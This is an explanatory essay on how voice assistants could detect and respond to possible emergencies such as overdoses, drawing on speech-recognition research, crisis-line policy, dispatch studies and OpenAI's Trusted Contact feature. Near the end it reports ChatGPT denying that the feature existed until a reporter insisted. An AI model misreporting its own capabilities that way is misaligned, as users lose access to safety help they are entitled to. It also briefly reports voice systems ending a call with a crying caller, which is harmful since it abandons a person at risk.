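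*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) distinguishes non-understandings, where the system detects that it has no interpretation, from misunderstandings, where it treats a wrong interpretation as correct. Bohus and Rudnicky recorded 46 people booking conference rooms by phone. The system failed to understand 17% of what the callers said and misunderstood another 13.5%. Both rates were about twice as high for non-native English speakers as for native speakers.

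Their ten responses to a non-understanding included asking the caller to repeat or rephrase, explaining what the caller could say, and moving on to a different question. A common rule at the time was to repeat the question after the first failure, offer more help after the second, and transfer the caller to a human operator after the third. That rule would not help a caller whose "pills" was transcribed as "bills", because the system would not detect the error.

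In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze studied how people handle bad transcripts. Eight operators guided eight users around a simulated campus, reading the users' words from a speech recogniser that got 42% of them wrong. When operators couldn't make sense of a transcript, asking about the user's surroundings helped them understand the next utterance better. Users who heard that the operator hadn't understood felt less successful at the task. With only eight pairs, the finding is tentative, but it suggests that asking "Are you feeling all right?" may work better than saying "Please repeat that."

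### Matching the question to the failure

A speech recogniser can fail because a television drowned out the speaker or because the speaker used a drug name it doesn't know. Repeating the sentence may help in the first case but probably not in the second. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries to tell such failures apart before asking the speaker a question.

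Peng and colleagues left an existing speech recogniser unchanged and trained small detectors on its internal activity. One detector is meant to flag words that were unclear in the audio. They trained it by adding noise, echoes and gaps to recordings and marking the words that changed in the transcript. A second looks for words that were clear but unfamiliar, such as jargon or accented speech, and was trained on the recogniser's errors in clean recordings. A third checks audio that produced no text for dropped words. A fourth is meant to identify the type of noise.

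The detectors tag the suspect words, and a language model, GPT-5.2, reads the tagged transcript and writes a question. The model may ask the user to repeat something or move somewhere quieter if the sound was poor, or to spell a word if it was unfamiliar. The system then transcribes and checks the reply, for up to three rounds.

On recordings of financial conference calls, the second detector found 57.96% of the wrongly transcribed words, while a standard confidence measure found 23.66% at about the same false-alarm rate. But Peng and colleagues had trained the detector partly on similar calls. On a collection of podcasts, audiobooks and online videos that it had not trained on, its lead was much smaller, at 29.7% to 26.0%.

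Asking helped most when the audio was bad. On noisy conference calls, three rounds of questions cut the word error rate from 17.57% to 12.12%, a 31% reduction. A language model that tried to correct the same transcripts without asking lowered the rate only to 17.08%, because the right words were missing from all the recogniser's alternatives. On clean recordings of people reading the news, asking had no clear advantage.

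The system's main weakness is undetected errors, because it asks no question about them and the transcript stays wrong. In background noise, the third detector found only 22% of dropped words, so the system would usually fail to ask about a lost "not". When the system detected an error but got its cause wrong, its question still produced about 60% of the usual improvement.

GPT-5.2 also played the users, knowing what each speaker had meant, and speech software read its replies aloud. The improvement shrank when the software imitated the original speaker's accent. Less cooperative simulated users made little difference to the final answers, but in those tests the system received their replies as text, not speech. Neither test resembles a conversation with someone who is drowsy, and asking a person with slurred speech to spell a drug's name could waste time. Even a clear spelling didn't always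 work, as the system wrote "Zoe" when one simulated user spelled "D-U-N-Z-O".

### Asking only for words that a repetition would fix

The system in *Proactive for Uncertainty* waits until the speaker has finished. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) presents PARDON, a system designed for noisy rooms that can interrupt while the person is still talking. PARDON tries to predict which words the recogniser would get right if it heard them again more clearly.

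Its training data are conversations recorded by two microphones at once, one across the room and one close to the speaker. The recogniser transcribes both recordings. Where the transcripts differ, a clearer repetition would probably change the result. A small network learns to predict those places from the distant recording alone. For each token it estimates

m = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

where e is the probability of an error that a repetition would fix, d is the probability that this error is a dropped word, and ℓ is the number of words dropped. So m is the expected number of errors that a repetition would correct at that point. PARDON subtracts a fixed cost for each word the speaker would have to repeat and adds up the results over a run of words. If the total exceeds the cost of an interruption, it asks for that run, usually by quoting the words on either side. A language model then uses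 the reply to correct those words and leaves the rest alone.

In office meetings, when 70% of its flags were correct, PARDON found 39.4% of the faulty tokens, compared with 25.9% for the next-best method. Asking for repetitions reduced the word error rate by up to 24% but required many interruptions. In one set of meetings, a 23% reduction took roughly five interruptions a minute, which few people would accept at home.

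These replies were simulated too. When Parashar and colleagues used the close microphone's recording of the original words rather than synthetic speech, the reduction was 16% instead of 23%. Neither kind of reply shows what happens when people rephrase, get annoyed or change the subject.

PARDON also treats every word as equally important. Suppose it transcribes "Well um you know I took all the bills" and estimates 0.7 fixable errors at each of the first four words and 0.4 at "bills". Suppose also that the penalty is 0.5 for each repeated word and 0.6 for interrupting. Before the interruption penalty, repeating the first four words gains 4 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.8. This is more than 0.6, so PARDON asks the speaker to repeat "Well um you know". Repeating "bills" gains 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1, so PARDON doesn't ask about that word.

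A developer could multiply each word's expected errors by a weight for the harm of leaving them uncorrected. With a weight of 0.1 for the opening words and 20 for "bills", the opening is no longer worth repeating, while "bills" has a net gain of 20 × 0.4 − 0.5, or 7.5. The assistant would ask "What did you say after 'all the'?" The weight has to depend on what the speaker might have said, since "bills" looks harmless in the transcript. PARDON doesn't estimate that, so the developer would also need the recogniser's list of alternatives.

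PARDON would also need to handle silence differently. When it asks about certain words and gets no reply, it deletes them. That may be sensible in a meeting, where the recogniser may have invented the words. But if someone said "I took all the pills" and then lost consciousness, PARDON would delete what might be the only evidence of an overdose.

### Four ways to ask about the pills

An assistant can limit its question to the unclear word. "Could you repeat that?" is the least intrusive question and lets the assistant hear the voice again. "Did you say pills or bills?" is quicker to answer, but the reply may give the assistant less of the speaker's voice to judge.

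"Have you taken more than you should?" addresses the danger more directly, and it covers someone who forgot their first dose and took a second. But "should" can sound like an accusation, and a person who meant to take 30 tablets might truthfully answer no. "How many did you take?" avoids both problems, as long as the assistant reads the number back in case it misheard.

Small changes in a question's wording can affect the answer. In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) analysed 83 exchanges about suicidal thoughts in recordings of British psychiatric appointments. Three-quarters of the psychiatrists' questions invited a "no", as in "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients answered "no" to 66% of these questions and to 43% of those that invited a "yes". The psychiatrists chose their own wording and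 may have used the negative form with patients who seemed safer, but patients with more suicidal thoughts were no more likely to get the positive form. An assistant should at least avoid questions that invite a "no", such as "You haven't taken too many, have you?"

"Are you thinking of killing yourself?" is a question about intent, so it would miss an accidental overdose. If the person has already swallowed the tablets, the assistant first needs to know what they took and how many. Asking about suicide would be an odd way to begin with a calm speaker who has a 2.1% chance of an overdose, but it is a reasonable second question for a crying speaker who has just said "I took all the pills".

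Many people worry that asking someone about suicide could put the idea into their head. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* (2019) reports a survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members thought that suicide research might increase participants' risk. *Practitioners’ perspective* (2025) quotes cancer-care professionals with the same fear.

The 2019 review concludes that discussing suicide often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts. In one small study it cites, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said they did not find the subject distressing. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (2026) cites meta-analyses and reviews that found no sign that asking about suicide causes suicidal thoughts. It adds that people often don't mention such thoughts unless someone asks.

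This research mostly concerns patients and study participants, who had some reason to expect personal questions. It doesn't show how someone holding an electricity bill would react if a smart speaker asked about suicide. The likely harm is shock or embarrassment, which is a reason to ask about the pills first. But when the signs are strong, fear of causing a suicide is a poor reason to avoid asking about it directly.

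### What the answer is worth

If the speaker is calm, a clear "no" lowers the chance of an overdose from 2.1% to about 0.2%. That is still slightly above 0.11%, the threshold above which asking was better than carrying on, but that threshold applies to a question that would uncover about nine in ten emergencies. Repeating a question the person has just answered would uncover far fewer, so the assistant should accept the answer and perhaps mention the poison centre's number.

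A denial in a crying voice deserves less trust. The crying has already raised the estimated chance of an overdose to 30%, and the assistant must not count it again toward that estimate. But it may also suggest that the person is hiding something. If half of the people who had taken an overdose would deny it, instead of one in ten, the same "no" would lower the estimate only to about 19%, and the assistant should keep talking. The realtime voice systems that heard a caller crying and still ended the call gave the denial far too much weight.

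Doctors can make the same mistake. McCabe and colleagues describe a crying patient who told a psychiatrist that she sometimes wanted it all to stop. The psychiatrist kept pressing for a yes or no, and moved on after she answered "no" when asked if she had ever harmed herself. They also cite an American study in which most patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts at their last contact with services. Some may have been telling the truth, since such thoughts can change quickly, but the finding suggests that denial is common among people at risk.

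A person may also deny danger because someone else is listening. If a violent partner is in the room, the only safe answer to "Are you safe?" is yes, and asking it aloud could provoke an attack. The harm of asking, c, may then exceed the value of the answer. The assistant could offer an ordinary-sounding choice ("Shall I send that to your phone?") and show the real question on the screen, though a controlling partner may check the phone too. Dispatchers have procedures for callers who can't speak freely, and assistants need similar ones.

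Silence is evidence only if the person could have answered. In the table, silence is five times as likely in an overdose as otherwise, so it raises a 30% probability of overdose to 69%, above the 52% threshold for calling. For the calm speaker, it raises the probability from 2.1% to only 10%, so the assistant should ask again. But crying people may be too upset to reply even if they are in no danger. If silence were only twice as likely in an overdose, the 30% probability would rise to 47%, and the assistant should ask once more before calling.

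### How many times to ask

Asking twice is a reasonable limit when the person doesn't reply. Someone who missed the first question because the television was on will probably miss an identical second one, so the assistant should ask the second time more loudly, by name, or through the person's phone. Asking a third time would cause further delay and add little information.

The two silences are partly dependent even if the second question differs from the first. If the second silence is only twice as likely in an overdose as without one, the estimate for the calm speaker rises from 10% to 18%, rather than to the 35% that another factor of five would give. The assistant has no useful questions left by then, so the lower threshold for calling, 9.2%, applies, and 18% is well above it.

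The default when nobody answers should therefore depend on how strong the evidence was before the assistant asked. Crash Detection's countdown on the ski slopes used the same default regardless. If the evidence was as strong as a transcript of "I took all the pills", the assistant should get help after its second question goes unanswered. Sending a neighbour who can knock on the door within a minute may do less harm than sending an ambulance if the alarm is false. If the chance of an emergency started at one in 10,000, two unanswered questions would raise it only to about one in 1,000, and the assistant should leave the person alone.

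Before calling for help, the assistant should say what it is about to do, for example "I'm going to ring your daughter unless you tell me not to." A person who ignored two questions may well respond to that. If someone isn't breathing, the assistant should start the call first and say this while it connects.

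## What crisis lines and emergency dispatchers do

Crisis counsellors and emergency dispatchers regularly decide whether to send help to someone who refuses it or can't speak. An assistant could copy many of their rules, but some make sense only because the person chose to call.

### From a conversation to an ambulance

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is the national crisis line in the United States. More than 200 independent centres answer its calls, texts and online chats. Each centre's rules must be consistent with the 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), which the Lifeline last revised in June 2024.

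Lifeline counsellors must ask everyone about suicide. The guide accompanying the *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* has them ask about suicidal thoughts in the past few days and then "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" They can reword the questions but should ask them within about five minutes, because someone who has already taken an overdose may not have time for a long conversation. If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor explores their desire to die, intent, ability to act on it, and anything that might hold them back.

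The policy requires urgent action when an attempt is in progress or the risk is imminent. An attempt is in progress if the person has already done something that is meant to kill them or could kill them. The guide's example is someone who says they have taken pills they believe could be lethal. A person is at imminent risk if the counsellor believes they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless somebody acts. One sign is that the person expresses both a desire and an intent to die and is capable of carrying it out. A relative's report of such statements can also count. The guide doesn't give a probability for "likely" or a number of hours for "very near future", so the counsellor has to judge both.

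The counsellor then works through these steps:

1. Try to get the person to take part in keeping themselves safe.
2. Agree on the least invasive measure that could work. This might be a written safety plan, a relative who comes over, a visit from a mobile crisis team of mental health workers, or a lift to a hospital.
3. Send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, if the person still can't or won't act or an attempt is already in progress.
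4. Confirm that help reached the person, for example by staying on the line until the crew arrives or by ringing the 911 centre. If it didn't, contact the person again or ask a friend to check on them.

A supervisor must be available at all hours and ideally approves any request for emergency services in advance. Afterwards, a supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a less invasive approach would have worked.

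Worried friends and relatives also call. The counsellor finds out what they know and tries to speak to the person at risk directly, perhaps by adding them to the call. The caller can sometimes help too, by removing tablets, keeping watch or taking the person to a hospital. The guide recommends letting callers stay anonymous only in certain cases, such as when a victim of domestic violence is calling about a partner who might retaliate.

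### How often counsellors send emergency services

Drapeau (2024) compiled the Lifeline's figures in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the Lifeline. The figures cover 38 centres from October 2020 to September 2021, before the Lifeline adopted the number 988.

| | Calls | Share of calls answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 336,894 | 100% |
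| Caller at imminent risk | 10,665 | 3.2% |
| Emergency services sent with consent | 2,705 | 0.8% |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 2,258 | 0.7% |
| Emergency services sent, person not found | 607 | 0.2% |

Counsellors sent emergency services on 5,570 calls. Even if all of those callers were at imminent risk, counsellors handled nearly half of the imminent-risk calls without emergency services.

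The figures don't show how often a conversation prevented an attempt. Centres reported that reducing the caller's risk had made a dispatch unnecessary on 46,090 calls, more than four times the number of calls they labelled as imminent risk. Drapeau couldn't tell how much the two categories overlapped, or whether counsellors still recorded an imminent risk if the caller had calmed down by the end of the call.

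Centres also differ widely in how often they send emergency services. In a 2007 sample of four, one sent them on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. For calls from worried third parties, the rates ranged from 0% to 20%. Some centres may get more callers in acute danger, and some have no mobile crisis team to send instead of the police. Drapeau also notes that definitions of imminent risk vary and that two counsellors may assess the same caller differently. An assistant that learned from counsellors' past decisions would learn these inconsistencies too.

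Crisis lines have also sent too little help. Researchers who listened to calls to an earlier American network in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in only six of them. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor started no rescue. This finding led to the Lifeline's rules on imminent risk. In 2012, counsellors at eight Lifeline centres sent help in 77% of attempts in progress. The results are not strictly comparable, because the later study relied on forms that counsellors filled in about their own calls, but the difference is large.

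### The case against sending help without consent

Counsellors send emergency services without the caller's consent in only a small share of calls, but the Lifeline receives a very large number of calls. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) counts 15.8 million since July 2022. If the 2020–21 rate still applied, there would have been roughly 100,000 such dispatches.

*The Problem with 988*, a 2024 report by Leigh, Latty and colleagues, argues that crisis lines should stop doing this. The hotline Trans Lifeline partly funded the report. The researchers surveyed 210 people who had been through a mental health crisis and interviewed 26. Of the 75 who said they were unlikely to contact a hotline in future, 66 said one reason was that they didn't want to deal with emergency responders, including police. Interviewees described officers tackling them and pointing weapons at them,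 and one said an officer had sexually assaulted them.

Others had learned to hide how they felt. One interviewee begins every call by denying any danger, even when actively suicidal, so that the counsellor won't call the police, but also tries to sound at enough risk to be taken seriously. The threat of an unwanted visit makes this caller's denials almost worthless as evidence.

The survey shows that these harms happen but not how common they are. Half of the respondents were trans and nearly three-quarters had a non-physical disability, so they don't represent callers in general. Drapeau, however, cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring law enforcement. Some of them would still call, so the poll doesn't measure how many people don't call because of this concern.

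Leigh and colleagues also cite independent research on psychiatric hospitals, which may admit people after an emergency visit. In one British study, almost half of former patients had symptoms of post-traumatic stress related to their stay. Another study linked feeling coerced at admission to a higher risk of attempting suicide after discharge. Hospitals admit people who are already in danger, so it is hard to tell how much of the later risk the admission caused. The research also covers psychiatric patients generally, not just those who arrived because of a call to a crisis line.

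The report's claim that the Lifeline understates how often it sends emergency services is less convincing. It relies on a survey in which, on average across 21 states, 3.6% of crisis calls led to a police dispatch. That survey included crisis lines outside the 988 network, and a few states with high rates pulled the average above the median of 2.0%.

The Lifeline accepts much of the criticism. In its statement on police involvement, *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention…* (2024), it acknowledges that police visits can traumatise people, leave them with large bills and deter them from seeking help again, and that encounters with police can be fatal. It also calls the effectiveness of a police response to suicide risk questionable. Its 2024 policy therefore requires centres to look for alternatives to 911 and to teach counsellors about these dangers.

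It still defends acting without consent as a last resort. It argues that people who contact a suicide line are usually ambivalent about dying, that extreme distress can stop them from seeing other ways to reduce their pain, and that psychosis or drugs may further impair their judgement. Emily Krebs, a suicide researcher who worked on *The Problem with 988*, told Mad in America that she welcomes the search for alternatives but that hotlines remain unsafe while involuntary hospitalisation is possible.

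The disagreement is partly about rights, but it also depends on rates that nobody knows. Suppose 1,000 people at imminent risk call, and counsellors send help to about 210 of them without consent, as the 2020–21 figures suggest. If sending help saves one in 50 of them, it saves about four lives. Now suppose the policy stops another 100 people at similar risk from calling. If a call would have saved one in 25 of them, four lives would be lost. These rates are invented, and small changes to them would make the policy save more lives than it loses, or fewer.

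The Lifeline's argument from callers' ambivalence is weaker for a home assistant. Someone who calls a suicide line has made an effort to reach help, which suggests that part of them wants it, but someone whose kitchen speaker overhears "I took all the pills" has not. An assistant therefore needs stronger evidence of danger than a crisis line does before it overrides a refusal, unless the person agreed to this kind of help when setting up the assistant.

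### Calls in which nobody speaks

When a 911 call drops, American dispatchers often call back. The person may explain that they sat on their phone, or the dispatcher may hear something worrying. If nobody answers, the dispatcher can send someone to check, as Summit County did with the skiers' phones. Calling back gives the dispatcher a second chance to gather evidence, which is why the realtime voice systems' failure with the crying caller was so serious.

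In the UK, an operator answers each 999 call and asks which service the caller needs. If nobody speaks but the operator hears suspicious noises or a disturbance, the operator forwards the call to the police, according to police chiefs cited in Full Fact's *It's not true that dialling 55 in a silent 999 call lets the police track your location*. Otherwise the operator may ask the caller to cough or tap the handset. If the operator still can't tell whether a mobile call is genuine, the call goes to Silent Solution, an automated system that tells the caller to press 55 to reach the police. The call ends if the caller stays silent and doesn't press 55, according to *Make Yourself Heard*, a guide from the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales.

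Norwich City Council's *The Silent Solution* explains that the 55 system doesn't cover landlines because accidental landline calls are rare. A silent landline call is therefore more likely to be a real emergency than a silent mobile call, so it gets a stronger response. An operator who hears only background noise may connect the caller to the police, and the line may stay open for up to 45 seconds after the caller hangs up.

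The 55 system will cut off some people who need help, including anyone who loses consciousness before pressing the keys. Operators accept this because so many silent mobile calls are accidental. An assistant that heard a fall or an alarming sentence before the silence has evidence the operator lacks, so it shouldn't end the call as the 55 system does.

Once a silent caller reaches the police, the call handler asks yes-or-no questions. The Week's *How 999 callers can ask for help* adds that the handler may ask a caller who still can't speak to tap the handset. This would suit someone whose violent partner is in the room, but only if the partner can't hear the questions. A handset held to the ear is fairly private, but a smart speaker can be heard across the room, so an assistant would have to ask through earphones or a screen and accept a tap or a key press as an answer.

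### Recognising a cardiac arrest by phone

In emergency services, over-triage means giving a patient a higher level of care than they need, and under-triage means giving too little. In trauma care, the American College of Surgeons has long accepted over-triage of roughly 25% to 35% to keep under-triage at or below 5%. Those tolerances are a poor guide for a home assistant because they apply to people already known to be injured, while most of what a home assistant hears is ordinary life.

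Dispatchers' performance can be measured better for cardiac arrest, because a national registry in Denmark later shows which patients had one. The dispatcher needs to recognise the arrest quickly so that the caller can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran a cascaded model on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls made in Copenhagen in 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests.

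| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrests recognised | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 33.0% | 20.9% |
| Median time to recognition | 54 seconds | 44 seconds |

The trained dispatchers missed more than a quarter of the cardiac arrests, and two-thirds of the arrests they suspected were false alarms. The model recognised 117 arrests that the dispatchers missed, and missed ten that they recognised.

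Dispatchers may have missed some arrests because they didn't ask enough questions. They checked whether the patient was conscious in 96% of the arrests they recognised, but in only 87% of those that the model alone recognised. Dispatchers also had more difficulty when the caller couldn't reach the patient, and some of those callers may have been unable to answer. Even so, an assistant can easily ask anyone who reports a collapse whether the person is awake and whether they are breathing.

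### Accurate alerts that changed nothing

A better detector helps only if dispatchers act on its alerts. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested this in a randomised trial at the same dispatch centre, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The model analysed 169,049 live calls. Of the eligible calls it flagged as a possible cardiac arrest, a random half triggered a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen and the other half did not.

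After exclusions, the trial had 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

The trial by Blomberg and colleagues may have missed a small benefit. It included only cardiac arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of those without an alert. The largest possible gain was therefore 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had planned the trial's size around a gain of ten.

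However, in 22 cases the alert was right and the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest. The trial didn't establish why, but dispatchers may have learned to discount the alerts because 82% were false. The tool also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher couldn't check whether it had detected something important or got a word wrong. An assistant that alerts a human reviewer could have the same problem, so it would help to include the words or sounds that triggered the alert and, where possible, the recording.

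If dispatchers in both groups had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That is an increase of only 2.7% in ambulances sent, which a city might well accept for a condition that kills within minutes. Sending 28 ambulances for each extra case would be harder to defend for a less urgent problem.

Some American dispatch centres now use AI from Corti, the company behind the Danish model. The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* reports that Seattle's fire department has run it on all emergency medical calls since December 2023 without telling the public, and that callers are being routed to a nurse line. The Copenhagen results are about spotting cardiac arrests, so they aren't evidence that the software can safely decide that a caller doesn't need an ambulance.

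### One question about a car crash

According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a statement from the agency that runs the city's 911 centre, AI has answered calls there since autumn 2023, but only when every operator is busy and the caller is within 200 metres of a car crash that someone has already reported. In August 2026, several news outlets wrongly reported that the city was replacing its 911 dispatchers with AI, and the newspaper that ran the original story corrected it.

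The AI asks whether the person is calling about that crash. If they give any answer other than "yes", in any language, they go back into the queue for a human operator. If they say "yes", the AI says that the centre already knows about the crash. It asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and says that otherwise they may hang up.

This works because once someone has reported a crash, another call from the same spot is probably about the same crash. If the software wrongly rejects a "yes", the caller just returns to the queue. A mistaken "yes" is more dangerous. Someone having a heart attack nearby might say it in confusion, or the software might mishear them. Asking people with more to report to stay on the line reduces that danger but doesn't remove it. OPCD says its compliance team has heavily audited the calls, but it gives no error rate.

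The agency is more willing to use AI on 311, the city's line for non-emergency requests. Its director, Karl Fasold, said in Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) that a mistake there is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience", whereas on 911 someone could die. A home assistant can't keep emergencies on a separate line, because a request to play music and a cry for help reach the same microphone. It can still copy the default of handing over to a person whenever an answer doesn't clearly fit what it expected.

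### What an assistant can copy and what it lacks

An assistant can readily adopt the Lifeline's preference for the least invasive measure. If someone admits to suicidal thoughts but hasn't acted on them, it can suggest that they ring a friend or put the tablets out of reach before it considers an ambulance. When a user is worried about somebody else, it can also follow the guidance on third parties by asking what that person said and whether the user can reach them, then helping the user to act.

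The Lifeline's practice of asking everyone about suicide does not suit AI assistants. The Lifeline justifies the question on the grounds that the person has contacted a suicide prevention service. Suicidal thoughts are much less common among people who ask a smart speaker for the weather, and the question would mostly alarm them.

Counsellors can postpone an ambulance partly because they are trained to calm people down. The evidence that conversation reduces risk comes from human counsellors and doesn't show that an artificial voice has the same effect. An assistant should therefore offer early to connect the person to a counsellor. This is less invasive than sending the police and provides the human conversation the Lifeline's procedure relies on.

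An assistant may know more about where a person is than a crisis line does. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the Lifeline generally routes calls by approximate location but still routes texts and chats by area code or zip code. A home speaker may have a registered address and a phone may have precise coordinates, but a chatbot in a web browser may have neither. An old address could send armed police to a stranger's door, so the assistant should check the address with the person. If the person can't answer, the assistant should tell the dispatcher how old the address is.

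An AI assistant also lacks a crisis centre's standing with the emergency services. The Lifeline requires its centres to seek a formal agreement with the nearest 911 centre, and a counsellor can ring that centre afterwards to find out what happened. Dispatchers don't know the assistant, and those in Grand County, Colorado, had already learned to screen out automated calls from phones. An assistant's call is more likely to be useful if the assistant states what it heard, how sure it is and whether the person has replied, and if the dispatcher can ask it questions.

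An AI assistant can do some of the follow-up. A device with a microphone can stay on until it hears the crew arrive, much as a counsellor stays on the line. If nobody comes, it can call again or try a neighbour. On a crisis line, a supervisor also meets with the counsellor within 72 hours to review the decision, using a form that covers whether a gentler approach would have worked. An assistant can't review its own decision this way, so the company that makes it would have to employ people to do so and give them access to recordings from somebody's home.

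## Deciding whom to alert and who makes the call

Most unclear signs of an emergency justify offering the person help, but far fewer justify alerting anyone else. An assistant can seek outside help in five main ways. The levels of certainty in the table are judgements based on the earlier cost table, not figures that companies publish.

| Route | Certainty needed | Speed | Consent | If the assistant was wrong |
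|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | Low | Seconds | Not needed, because nobody else learns anything | The person ignores it |
| Offer to place a call | Low to offer, a clear "yes" to dial | Seconds | Given on the spot | The person cancels or explains |
| Alert a contact chosen in advance | Moderate | Minutes to hours | Given at set-up | The contact stops worrying but still knows |
| Ask company staff to review | Moderate | Up to an hour or more | Sometimes only the terms of service | Staff can stop an alert but have read the conversation |
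| Refer to the police | High | Depends on the investigation | None | Often nobody can undo the harm |

### Help that the person can accept or ignore

The earlier estimate of a 2.1% chance of an overdose for a calm speaker is more than enough to justify mentioning a helpline, but the helpline has to suit the danger. Someone who has accidentally swallowed too many tablets needs a poison centre or an ambulance, not a suicide line. A phone number also doesn't help someone who can't reach a phone.

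An assistant that can make calls can remove that obstacle by asking, "Shall I ring the poison centre?" A "yes" gives consent and is also evidence of a real emergency, since few people accept an ambulance they don't need.

Phone and home assistants can already place such calls, but the user usually has to ask. An iPhone owner can tell Siri to call the emergency services, and Google's assistant can dial them from an Android phone. Alexa Emergency Assist, a paid service Amazon introduced in the United States in 2023, connects a subscriber who says "Alexa, call for help" to a trained agent, who can talk to them and request police, firefighters or an ambulance. Most home assistants don't have a person in this role. The service can also listen for smoke alarms and breaking glass, but when it detects them it notifies the owner, who decides what to do.

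A spoken request for help is much easier to act on than an ambiguous sign. When someone says "I took all the pills," or the assistant hears a thud followed by silence, no one has asked for help, so the assistant has to offer it.

### An alert to someone the user chose

In May 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that can alert a friend or relative if an adult user seems to be at risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe these steps:

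1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives an email address, preferably with a phone number.
2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role. The feature stays off unless they accept within a week.
3. Automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they find it, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation.
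5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no transcript or other details of the chat.

If the user hasn't received the warning, OpenAI doesn't send the conversation for review or notify the contact. The warning gives the user a chance to clear up a misunderstanding or call the contact first. Someone who doesn't want help may also learn from it to stop typing. Users can remove their contact at any time, but neither document mentions a way to stop a particular alert.

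Leaving the transcript out of an alert protects the user's privacy but can hide how urgent the situation is. A contact could receive the same message whether the user had described a bleak week or reported swallowing tablets. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests that contacts start with a general question, ask directly about suicide if they are worried, and call the emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. A contact who doesn't know about the tablets might spend the first ten minutes on general questions. One solution would be to ask users at set-up whether an alert may include one extra fact, such as a possible overdose.

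OpenAI already had a similar system for teenagers. Parents can link their account to their teenager's and may receive an alert if software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says parents can't read the conversations and receive only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. In August 2026 the company also planned alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

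An adult can choose a trusted contact to receive alerts, but an alert about a teenager may go to a parent. If the teenager's distress is about violence at home, alerting a parent could make things worse, so reviewers would need to look for signs of violence first.

### When an hour is too long

Human review takes time, but it can remove many false alarms. Suppose software flags 1,000 conversations, of which 100 involve a serious risk, and reviewers approve alerts for 90% of the serious cases and 5% of the others. They would send 135 alerts, of which 90, or two-thirds, would be justified. Without review, only a tenth would be. The price is ten missed cases and a delay for everyone else. (These figures are invented.)

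That trade-off is good for someone who has suicidal thoughts but no immediate plan to act on them, because a friend who calls that evening may still help a great deal. It is terrible for someone who has stopped breathing and needs chest compressions at once. An overdose falls in between, depending on the drug, the amount and how long ago the person took it. An assistant that doesn't know those facts shouldn't assume that an hour's delay is safe.

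The hour also covers only the review. The contact still has to see the message and reach the person, and an alert sent overnight may go unread until morning. OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact isn't an emergency service. An assistant that suspects an overdose should therefore urge the person to call for help now, or offer to place the call, while any review continues.

The one-hour target may become harder to meet if many people sign up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. If a million such users had named a contact and the software flagged 1% of them each week, reviewers would receive 10,000 cases, or about 60 an hour. At ten minutes a case, the company would need ten reviewers working at all times.

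If the doubt is about what someone said, reviewers would also need the recording. OpenAI told NPR in September 2026 that Trusted Contact isn't available in ChatGPT's voice mode, so it doesn't have this problem yet. The company is working on adding the feature there.

### A safeguard that users may never find

NPR also found that Trusted Contact was hard to find. The reporter, an editor and several other ChatGPT users had never received a notice about it. When a colleague opened the app for the first time, neither the sign-up process nor the bot mentioned it. The colleague then asked about it, and the bot replied that it didn't see such a feature and that another app might have one. It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted.

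This was an informal test with a handful of people. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so nobody outside the company can tell how typical these people's experience was.

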